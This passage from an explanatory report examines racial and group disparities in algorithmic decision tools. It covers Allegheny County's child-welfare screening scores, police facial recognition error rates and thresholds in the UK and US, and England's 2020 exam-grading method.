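The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If it is 18 or more and one of the children is under 16, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. Supervisors did so for 21% of the children whom the tool's first version flagged this way (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). For low-scoring families without young children, a notice recommends against investigating. In all other cases the screener weighs the number along with the rest of the report. The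 investigator who visits the boy's home does not see the score.

### Predicting the agency's own decision

No record shows which children are in danger at home, so the tool predicts which children will be removed. Removal is serious and well recorded, but it happens only when an investigator thinks a child is unsafe and a court agrees. The tool is therefore predicting what the agency and the courts will do. If they remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, the score will reflect that difference, which is a form of label bias.

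There is some evidence that agencies treat Black and white children at the same risk differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite work by Baron and colleagues in Michigan, where reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite research suggesting that Black children face a higher risk of maltreatment, much of it connected with poverty, since racial differences in confirmed abuse resemble those in infant mortality and low birth weight. Both could be true, in which case the racial gap in removals would be larger than the real gap in risk.

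The record is also incomplete in the same way as bail records. The model learned from families the county had investigated, and nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the others. The tool also affects its own future data, because a high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to a removal, and developers can use that removal to build the next version. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The ACLU's report, *The Devil is in the Details*, gives this loop as a reason for not judging whether the tool was accurate.

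The score does seem to reflect more than patterns in officials' decisions. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado tool that was built by the same developers and also predicts removal. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, across the main racial and ethnic groups. Hospitals record these visits independently of the child-protection agency.

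### Whose lives are in the data

A mother treated for depression through a county program leaves a record in the data warehouse, while one who sees a private therapist through her employer's insurance does not. In the Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Bruce Noel, who oversees the county's screeners, said that families involved with public systems would get higher scores than white middle-class families, who have less contact with those systems.

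Because the score lacks private insurance data, a mother who relies on public care may face an investigation she would have avoided if she could have afforded private care. Children in a privately insured family may be in danger that the score does not reflect. County officials told the Associated Press that they were considering adding private insurance data, which would make coverage more equal by extending it to more people.

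For the audit, the county supplied records of reports from 2010 to 2014 and the model's weights as of July 2021. The auditors counted a household as Black if the report listed at least one Black person, and compared how often the two groups had records that the tool could use:

| Someone in the household has ever... | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
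| been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

A family cannot change an input that records whether something has *ever* happened. A father who spent one night in the county jail at 19 still has that record at 40, even if prosecutors dropped the charge. The benefits record barely distinguishes one Black family from another, since nearly all of them have it.

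The version in the audit also used records of mental-health and addiction treatment, which can reveal a disability. Among people who matched on every other input, the auditors found scores up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had such a record. That increase could trigger the default investigation for a household otherwise scoring 15, 16 or 17.

These inputs added very little accuracy. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it did not, the full model had a 73.9% chance of ranking the removed child higher. The auditors rebuilt the model without the juvenile-probation records, then without all the "ever" inputs, and got 73.7% each time. Leaving out the mental-health records also changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

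The county could therefore have dropped these records with almost no loss in performance by its own measure. Most of the racial gap would have remained, however. In reports listing five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever" inputs, the gap would have been 15.6 points, presumably because the remaining inputs contain much of the same information.

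Parents in Allegheny cannot check any of this, because the county does not tell them their scores. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that disclosure might discourage people from seeking help. But parents who know that treatment leaves a record could be discouraged even without seeing their scores. Douglas County, Colorado, said it would share scores with families who asked.

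### One score for the whole household

In the audit, the tool's rules put 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households in the high-risk group. Much of this difference appears only after the tool combines the scores of the children in each household. Before that step, similar shares of Black and non-Black children got each score, except at 1 and 20.

The auditors give the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the youngest, but the household counts as high risk because of the oldest child's score.

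Scoring a household by its highest-scoring child raises scores overall, and raises them more for larger families. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance of a household including such a score would be 15% with one child and 39% with three (1 − 0.85³). The actual increase is smaller because siblings' scores are similar. Reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so the rule raises their scores more. But Black households also scored higher than non-Black households of the same size, so family size does not fully explain the racial difference in scores.

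The county has a reasonable case for looking at the whole family. Its staff already had to assess every child on a report before the tool existed, and an investigator who visits because of the 15-year-old can also see the 5-year-old. The developers' testing is weaker because they generally reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, while screeners use it for households. When the auditors tested the tool the way the county used it, they sometimes found lower accuracy and wider racial differences.

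The gap found in the audit of old records also appeared when the tool was in use. According to the Associated Press, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the first version, used from August 2016 to May 2018, marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for mandatory investigation.

### What the screeners changed

Screeners do not have to follow the score. To measure how much their choices mattered, Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every household that scored 15 or more, which would have led to roughly as many investigations.

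| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Screeners with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The threshold of 15 produces one of the tool's largest gaps, but the screeners' gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold the researchers tried from 10 upward. Interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors suggest this is because staff considered everything they knew about a report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. Some disregarded a high score if they thought it was mainly due to the family's poverty.

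Dalton called the comparison hypothetical because the county would never use the tool alone. That is true, but the comparison matters for any agency tempted to automate the decision to save money, or to discipline staff who override the score.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the screeners did. They argue that the screeners were trying to judge something else, such as the immediate danger to the child. A call can describe an immediate danger to a child whom no court is likely to remove, or an old problem in a family with a long record.

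The table also shows that the county investigated more children of both races after it began using the tool. The gap narrowed because the rate rose 12 points for white children and 9 points for Black children.

### Before and after the tool

Cheng and colleagues had only a year and a half of data from before the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues had 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, a reduction of about 31%.

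The researchers then used the latest version of the tool to score every report since 2013, including those made before the county had a tool. Among reports with the same score, the gap had been 6.4 points and fell by 3.1. It fell most in the high-risk group, where it had been about 9 points and fell by 6, which suggests that the default caused much of the change. The overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, but the reduction in the high-risk group lasted.

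Comparing before and after is difficult because other things also change. For example, Pennsylvania had recently widened its legal definition of abuse, and the opioid crisis had affected mostly white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation and who reported it, but they had no comparison group for the screening result because the county investigates every report of abuse.

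For removals, the researchers could use abuse reports as a comparison group. The tool could not change which of these reports the county investigated, but a general shift in how the agency treated Black and white families should affect them too. The Black-white gap in removals within three months of a report fell by about 1.8 percentage points for neglect and 0.1 points for abuse. From the difference, the researchers estimate that the tool reduced the gap in neglect cases by 1.7 points, or about 48% of the earlier 3.5-point gap.

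The 48% figure is uncertain because the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from essentially no effect to a reduction of 3.5 points, which would have closed the gap completely.

Investigators do not see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. The evidence suggests that it mainly led them to investigate more white children at high risk of removal. If so, part of the narrowing of the racial gap in removals may have come from courts removing more white children rather than from Black families keeping children they would otherwise have lost.

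Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the county's decisions improved for both races. They counted a report as a miss if the county chose not to investigate it and a court removed a child within six months. Misses fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. Investigations that did not lead to a removal within six months fell from 37% to 36% of reports about white children and from 43% to 41% of reports about Black children. These are shares of all neglect reports, so they are not false negative or false positive rates. Both measures also depend on removal as the test of whether an investigation was needed, although a visit can help a family in other ways.

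Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. They built the tool under a contract with the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company, all of which they disclose. In 2022, the Associated Press reported that an unpublished analysis by the developers had found that the tool had no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations. The drop and partial rebound show how much the answer can depend on which years are compared, although that may not be why the two analyses differ.

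### How a skewed score can narrow a gap

The audit compares the tool's flags for Black and non-Black households, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the county's decisions with its earlier ones. Both findings can be right, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the county gets 1,000 neglect reports about Black children and 1,000 about white children. The tool puts 330 of the reports about Black children and 200 of those about white children in the high-risk group, the same rates as in the audit. The investigation rates are invented.

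| | Reports | Investigated before the tool | Investigated with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children, high risk | 330 | 231 (70%) | 264 (80%) |
| Black children, others | 670 | 268 (40%) | 221 (33%) |
| **Black children, all** | 1,000 | 499 (50%) | 485 (49%) |
| White children, high risk | 200 | 120 (60%) | 152 (76%) |
| White children, others | 800 | 272 (34%) | 248 (31%) |
| **White children, all** | 1,000 | 392 (39%) | 400 (40%) |

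The gap between Black and white children is 13 points in the tool's own flags (33% against 20%), compared with 10.7 points in the screeners' decisions before they had the tool. Once they had it, the gap in their decisions fell to 8.5 points. They had been treating Black and white children with similar records differently, and the tool made their decisions more consistent.

The score also limits how far the gap can fall. If the county investigated 78% of high-risk reports and 32% of the others, whatever the child's race, there would still be a gap of 6 points, all of it due to the scores. Whether that remaining gap is justified depends on how well removal measures danger, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show. The improvement over unaided screeners also does not address the auditors' narrower complaint that the county could have built a tool without some of these records and lost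 almost no accuracy.

A screening tool can affect only part of the racial gap in foster care placements. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) cites an estimate by Baron and colleagues that screening accounts for 19% of the unwarranted gap, and decisions during investigations for the other 81%.

### A randomized trial

Grimon and Mills ran an experiment to separate the score's effect from that of other changes. From November 2020 to March 2022, software in a large Colorado county randomly decided, for each household, whether the team reviewing a report could see the score. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five people made the decisions together, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

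The trial also had a better measure of harm than removal. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, into an index. Children whose teams could see the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on the index (p = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though that result alone falls just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068). The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

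Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarizing a family's history, which left the team more time to consider the new allegation and what had changed at home. They estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, both in preventing harm and in avoiding extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. This agrees with the comparison in Allegheny.

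The trial provides much weaker evidence on race, because only 170 of the children (3.6%) were Black. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both at about the same rate. These groups are small, however, and the estimates are imprecise. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software command that mishandled the calculation.

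Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County about 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to a score. They found no significant relationship between scores and decisions. Caseworkers called scores in the middle of the scale "useless". When a score differed from their own view, they usually explained the difference away, for example by saying that the tool relied too much on old problems or lacked information about a child's injuries. In two cases a high score changed a decision, both times toward an investigation.

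Timing may explain part of the difference between the two counties. Caseworkers in Douglas County looked at the score after their initial discussion, when most had already made up their minds. In the trial, teams looked at it after reading the report aloud and before deliberating, so it had more chance to affect their discussion. Counting reversed decisions would also miss changes in what a team paid attention to. Both studies suggest that workers do not simply follow the score, which makes Allegheny's default more important to its results.

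### Tools in other places

Several governments have abandoned predictive screening tools. Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped commercial ones after short trials because of high error rates and because nobody outside the companies could see how they worked, according to Cheng and colleagues. New Zealand stopped a project by Vaithianathan and colleagues after the responsible minister objected that the children were "not lab rats". California spent $195,273 exploring a model that Putnam-Hornstein's team developed, then gave it up partly because of concerns about racial equity. Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool modeled on Allegheny's in 2018 and later stopped using it because of similar concerns.

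Eiermann's 2024 study is the broadest, covering more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. These counties used scores during investigations, not to decide which reports to investigate. The most common tool, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, predicts whether an agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months, and a high score usually brings a second review by a supervisor. After counties adopted such tools, agencies confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, and about as often as before among white children. Confirmations rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. A tool can therefore narrow a racial gap while increasing intervention in poor families.

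In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organization, the Eticas Foundation, of a national system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources. The auditors concluded that in practice it detected poverty, and that it often scored children who were not in its training data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it has never been released.

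Allegheny apparently still uses its tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it in the present tense and treat the third version, introduced in 2019, as the latest. Eiermann counted 20 states whose agencies had used predictive tools at some point since 2013, some of which have since stopped.

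## Facial recognition: systems that identify some groups less accurately

A face search has a right answer, so a tester who knows who is in the photograph can count the mistakes. Nobody can fully check Allegheny County's scores this way.

Police mostly use such searches after a crime, to identify an unknown person in a picture from a security camera or a phone. British police call this retrospective facial recognition. In live facial recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people.

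### How a face search works

Suppose a shop's camera records a woman stealing a coat. An officer uploads a still, and the software finds the face, locates the eyes and straightens the picture. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. The developers trained the network on large collections of labeled photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person gave similar templates and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones.

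The software compares the woman's template with that of every photograph in the police database and gives each pair a similarity score. It drops every pair below the threshold and lists the rest from most to least similar. A trained operator compares the faces on this candidate list with the woman's by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer.

A search can go wrong in two ways. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one candidate. The false negative rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return the right person. The true positive identification rate is one minus the false negative rate.

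Every extra photograph in the database is another chance of a false match. If two different people's photographs have a chance *f* of scoring above the threshold, and the database holds *N* photographs, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With one false match in every 10 million comparisons, a search of a 10,000-person watchlist would return a wrong candidate 0.1% of the time. With 180,000 photographs the rate would be 1.8%, and with 19 million, about the size of the UK's national police database, it would be 85%. Real rates should grow more slowly, because this calculation treats the comparisons as independent, while false matches tend to cluster on faces that resemble many others. A bigger database also returns closer lookalikes, which makes the operator's job harder.

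### Where the errors come from

Different base rates were enough to produce unequal false alarms with COMPAS, but they do not explain unequal false matches in facial recognition. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply when prediction is perfect, and facial recognition software is nearly perfect on good photographs. If the software makes many more false matches for one group, the cause is how it was built or set up.

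Training images are one cause of these differences in accuracy. A network that has learned from few pictures of Black women may give different Black women templates that are too similar, so that strangers get high similarity scores. Photograph quality is another cause. Dark or blurred pictures lose the detail that distinguishes faces, and a camera set for light skin can underexpose dark skin. Poor photographs mostly make the software miss the right person. The third cause is using one threshold for everybody. If strangers in one group get higher similarity scores with each other than strangers in another group do, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group.

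### From *Gender Shades* to NIST's tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought the problem to wide attention with *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin tone, and had three commercial programs label each face as male or female. The worst program mislabeled 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none mislabeled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The study tested sex classification, which is a different task from identifying someone, though people often cite it as evidence about police searches.

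In 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests face software, ran 189 identification programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. False positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. The rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and they were higher for women than for men. Rates of missed matches differed much less. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, still gives the 10-to-100 range as its short answer on bias.

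NIST's results suggest that the gap is not inevitable. Several programs developed in China did not have higher false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training images contribute to the gap. Some programs that search databases had no detectable gap.

NIST keeps testing as vendors submit new versions. In August 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that accuracy gaps between vendors were narrowing in database searches. A month later, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that gaps between demographic groups remained in tests that compare two photographs.

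CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that, in the best-performing program as of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These are two narrow groups, probably near opposite ends of the range, and a ratio can become very large when the lower rate is close to zero. Still, the figure shows that the most accurate program overall can produce false positives at unequal rates across groups.

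### The test of the UK's police software

The UK has the most detailed public test of a system in police use. Forces can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. Cognitec makes the software. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) to measure the software's accuracy and published the results in December 2025.

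The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, plus some police cadets. It mixed these with about 180,000 real custody photographs, 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose custody-style photograph was in the database and 3,914 searches with that photograph removed.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But software without a threshold returns somebody every time, including when the right person is not there. These are the results with a threshold:

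| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system would return a wrong candidate in 4 of every 10,000 searches for white people who are not in the database, compared with 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people. Nearly all the errors for Black people involved women, as the rate for Black men was 40 in 10,000. People over 41 had far fewer wrong matches than younger people.

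Raising the threshold reduces the number of people affected by false positives but widens the gap between groups as a ratio. The false positive rate for Black volunteers is about four times the white rate at 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and well over a hundred times at 0.80. By 0.90 there are no false positives for anyone. Raising the COMPAS threshold similarly cut false positives but widened the ratio. At 0.90, the facial recognition software still performed unevenly, finding 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

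Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference between white volunteers and the others (p < 0.001), but the hundredfold ratio is less certain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error equal to the rate, as happens when every false positive comes from a single volunteer, here one of 168. One more or one fewer such volunteer would have changed the ratio a great deal. The Black women's rate comes from only 60 people and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

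The test is an imperfect guide to real searches for two reasons. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and mostly well posed, so the software probably does worse on a frame from a shop's ceiling camera. The test database also had equal numbers from each group, which the real one surely does not. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, 69% of the people were white men and 1% were Black women. If the 19 million photographs have the same mix, the real database holds about 440 times as many white men as the test database, but only about 6 times as many Black women. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so false positives should be more common in real searches than in the test for every group, and the gap between groups should be smaller.

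### What a match is worth

A false match harms someone whose custody photograph appears on the list, and who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the shop's footage. The person harmed may have no convictions. The database includes large numbers of people whom police never charged, according to Wilding and Milmo in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*.

The laboratory estimated that if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, 25% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70 would be Black and 31% Asian, although those groups made up 10% and 8% of the arrests. Some of that excess comes from the evenly balanced test database. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the software's bias. Its figures support this, since Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates when police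 searched equally for all groups and 9% when searches followed arrests.

Base rates affect how likely a match is to be correct, though they do not explain the software's errors. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 300 of the women are in the database. At the rates in the test, the software returns the right woman in 298 searches and only wrong women in 69 of the other 700. If only 20 of the women are in the database, it returns the right woman in 20 searches and only wrong women in 97, so 83% of the candidate lists do not include the right woman. The same calculation for white women gives about 5%.

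In practice, facial recognition may perform closer to the pessimistic estimates. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or 2%. These figures include searches of a separate database of child-abuse images. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

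An operator therefore has less reason to trust a score of 0.80 for a Black woman than for a white woman, if both are equally likely to be in the database. The Cognitec software failed both calibration and error-rate balance, so Brian Hedden and the defenders of equal error rates could agree that it was unfair.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

The government knew about the problem long before it published the test. The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*, that the Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of them that October.

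Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes what happened next, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher match threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the next month. According to the documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces called the results "of limited benefit".

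How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing leads were right. Suppose the stricter setting still found about 92% of the people who were in the database, as a threshold of 0.90 did in the laboratory. Only 14% of searches returned anyone at the stricter setting, so the right person could have been in the database for at most about 15% of searches. The original setting returned leads in 56% of searches, so in at least 41% of all searches it would have returned only wrong people. But blurred pictures get lower scores, so a strict threshold misses more of the right people when the pictures are blurred. If the stricter setting found only a quarter of the people who were in the database, all the lost leads could have been genuine. The police documents, as reported, do not show how many were, and the decision should have depended on that.

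The police have not said which threshold they now use. A chief constable sets it for all forces on the council's behalf. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in more than 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, it reaches that rate only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups appear.

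The bodies that were supposed to oversee the system criticised the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before publication and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said in a statement (2025) that the system was deployed "without adequate safeguards in place".

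### The replacement

The government has bought new software from the company Idemia. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), the laboratory found settings at which the software is highly accurate, with no significant difference between groups. That finding applies only to some settings, and the old software also has a setting, 0.90, that gives no false positives for any group. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to stay within the unbiased settings.

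On 25 March 2026, Jones told Parliament that police would test the new system "in the coming months" and then decide whether to roll it out. The old software was therefore still in use more than a year after police chiefs learned of its bias. In November, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promised a law on police use of the technology and an independent body to enforce it.

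### The police case

Speed is the main argument for these searches. South Wales Police found that they cut the time needed to identify a suspect from about 14 days to minutes, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023). The factsheet's 2025 update cites an identification made within ten minutes and the case of a man who admitted 79 burglaries. Police can also use the searches to identify people who have died or gone missing. Home Office tests found that a software upgrade in 2021 increased the number of correct matches sevenfold.

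In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Missed matches also harm people, who may likewise belong disproportionately to one group. Witnesses and officers misidentify people too, so a fair assessment of the software would compare its mistakes with theirs. The Home Office's examples are successes, so they don't allow that comparison.

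Live recognition has a better record in tests, partly because it searches a smaller list. In *Biometrics*, another written answer, Lord Hanson (2026) cites a false alert for one in 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000, and no significant differences by sex, age or ethnicity at the police's settings. Even a rare error can be serious for the person misidentified. Cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He is suing the Metropolitan Police.

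### What the human check catches

Ministers respond to criticism by pointing out that the software does not make the decisions. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review each candidate match, and they must find other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test these checks.

Human operators may not catch most of the software's errors. The software selects the faces most similar to the suspect's from millions, and people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else. An operator who knows the software's ranking may also defer to it.

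His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police, reported on the practice in November 2026. According to CaraComp's account of the findings, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure was 56% before the threshold was briefly raised, although the two counts may not cover the same searches. The inspectors found that some officers had relied on possible matches without enough further checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with nothing on file to explain why. They had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The data-protection regulator reached a similar view that year, finding weaker compliance for retrospective searches than for live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance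 in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Poor records also make this figure less reliable, because a force that does not log a search cannot easily trace an arrest back to it. The Joint Committee's letter mentions allegations of wrongful arrests of minority ethnic men, including an Asian man arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. The committee asked the Home Office how it keeps count of such mistakes.

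### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The best-documented wrongful arrests are American. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a poor still from the shop's video with his old driver's license photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. The lineup largely repeated the software's error instead of providing independent evidence, because the software had chosen Williams for looking like the thief and the contractor was judging the same resemblance. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a lineup that directly follows one.

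Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 for a crime committed in a town he said he had never visited. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Williams, Parks and Woodruff are Black, as are Michael Oliver, Randal Reid and Alonzo Sawyer, who were involved in other early cases. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face searches. It concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects before arresting them by doing basic work such as checking alibis.

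More cases have followed. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man, in April 2025, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. CaraComp also reported that a grandmother spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

The racial pattern is stark, but it does not measure the software's bias. These are only the cases that lawsuits and journalists brought to light, and nobody has published the number of searches by race needed to calculate rates. If police search mostly for Black suspects, in a database where Black people are overrepresented, most victims of wrong matches will be Black even if the software errs at the same rate for every group. In the known cases, police also had evidence that contradicted the match, or could easily have found it, and better software would not fix that failure.

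Correct matches can also widen racial gaps. In 2022, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared American cities and found that where police used face recognition, arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for white people than elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the software caused the gap, because cities that buy it may differ from others in ways the comparison did not account for. But the finding is consistent with how police use the software. They choose whose picture to upload, and the database contains people they have arrested before, so even a program with equal error rates across racial groups would find suspects mainly among people already on file.

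## Education: judging students by the record of their school or group

A predictive score in education often depends partly on other people, such as earlier classes at the same school or students of the same race. Using information about them can improve a forecast, but a student may then gain or lose because of other people's records. England used such information to set exam grades in 2020, Wisconsin used it to identify students who might need help, and a Dutch agency used a similar rule to choose whose homes to inspect.

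### England's grades without exams

In March 2020 the UK government canceled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. They included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. The exams regulator, Ofqual, still had to produce grades, and set out its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

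Teachers predicted each student's grade in each subject and ranked the students taking it. The predictions would have given an A or A* (the top grade) to 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools predicted more generously than others, so using the predictions unadjusted would have favoured students with optimistic teachers. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades.

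For most students, Ofqual therefore kept the ranking and discarded the predicted grade. At A level, the calculation had four steps:

1. Work out what share of the school's students got each grade or better in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16.
3. Go down the teachers' ranking, giving out grades to match the adjusted shares as closely as possible.
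4. Move the grade boundaries for the whole country where necessary, to keep national results in line with earlier years.

For any grade, the adjusted share in step 2 is *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*). Here *c* is the school's past share, and *q* is the share this year's students would get if they did as well as students nationally with the same GCSE results. *p* is the same forecast for the school's earlier students, and *r* is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records. A student's own GCSE results could change how many high grades the school had available, but not the order in which its students received them.

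### The strongest student at a weak school

Suppose 60 students at a school took A-level biology over the previous three years. Six of them got a B and nobody did better. This year 20 students are taking it. The teachers rank one girl first and expect her to get an A*. Her GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally. The GCSE results of all the other students, past and present, are in the sixth of Ofqual's ten bands.

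In Ofqual's illustrative table, students in the top band have a 36.1% chance of an A* and a 78.6% chance of an A or better. In the sixth band the chances are 0.2% and 3.8%. Replacing one sixth-band student in a class of 20 with a top-band student therefore raises the predicted share of A*s by 1.8 percentage points and the share of A or better by 3.7 points. The school's past share of both is zero, so the prediction for the class is 0.36 of an A* and 0.75 of a grade of A or better. After rounding, the class gets one A and no A*, and the A goes to the top-band student.

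The GCSE adjustment helped her, since the school's record alone would have given her a B. But she could get an A* only if the national adjustment in step 4 lifted her over the boundary. Her grade also depended on her classmates' GCSEs. A second student with equally good results would have raised the class's entitlement to 0.72 of an A*, and the girl would have received one.

The method had some logic, because most students nationally with her GCSE results do not get an A*. But her teachers knew much more about her than her GCSE results, and the calculation used none of it except their opinion that she was better than her classmates.

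### Who gained from small classes

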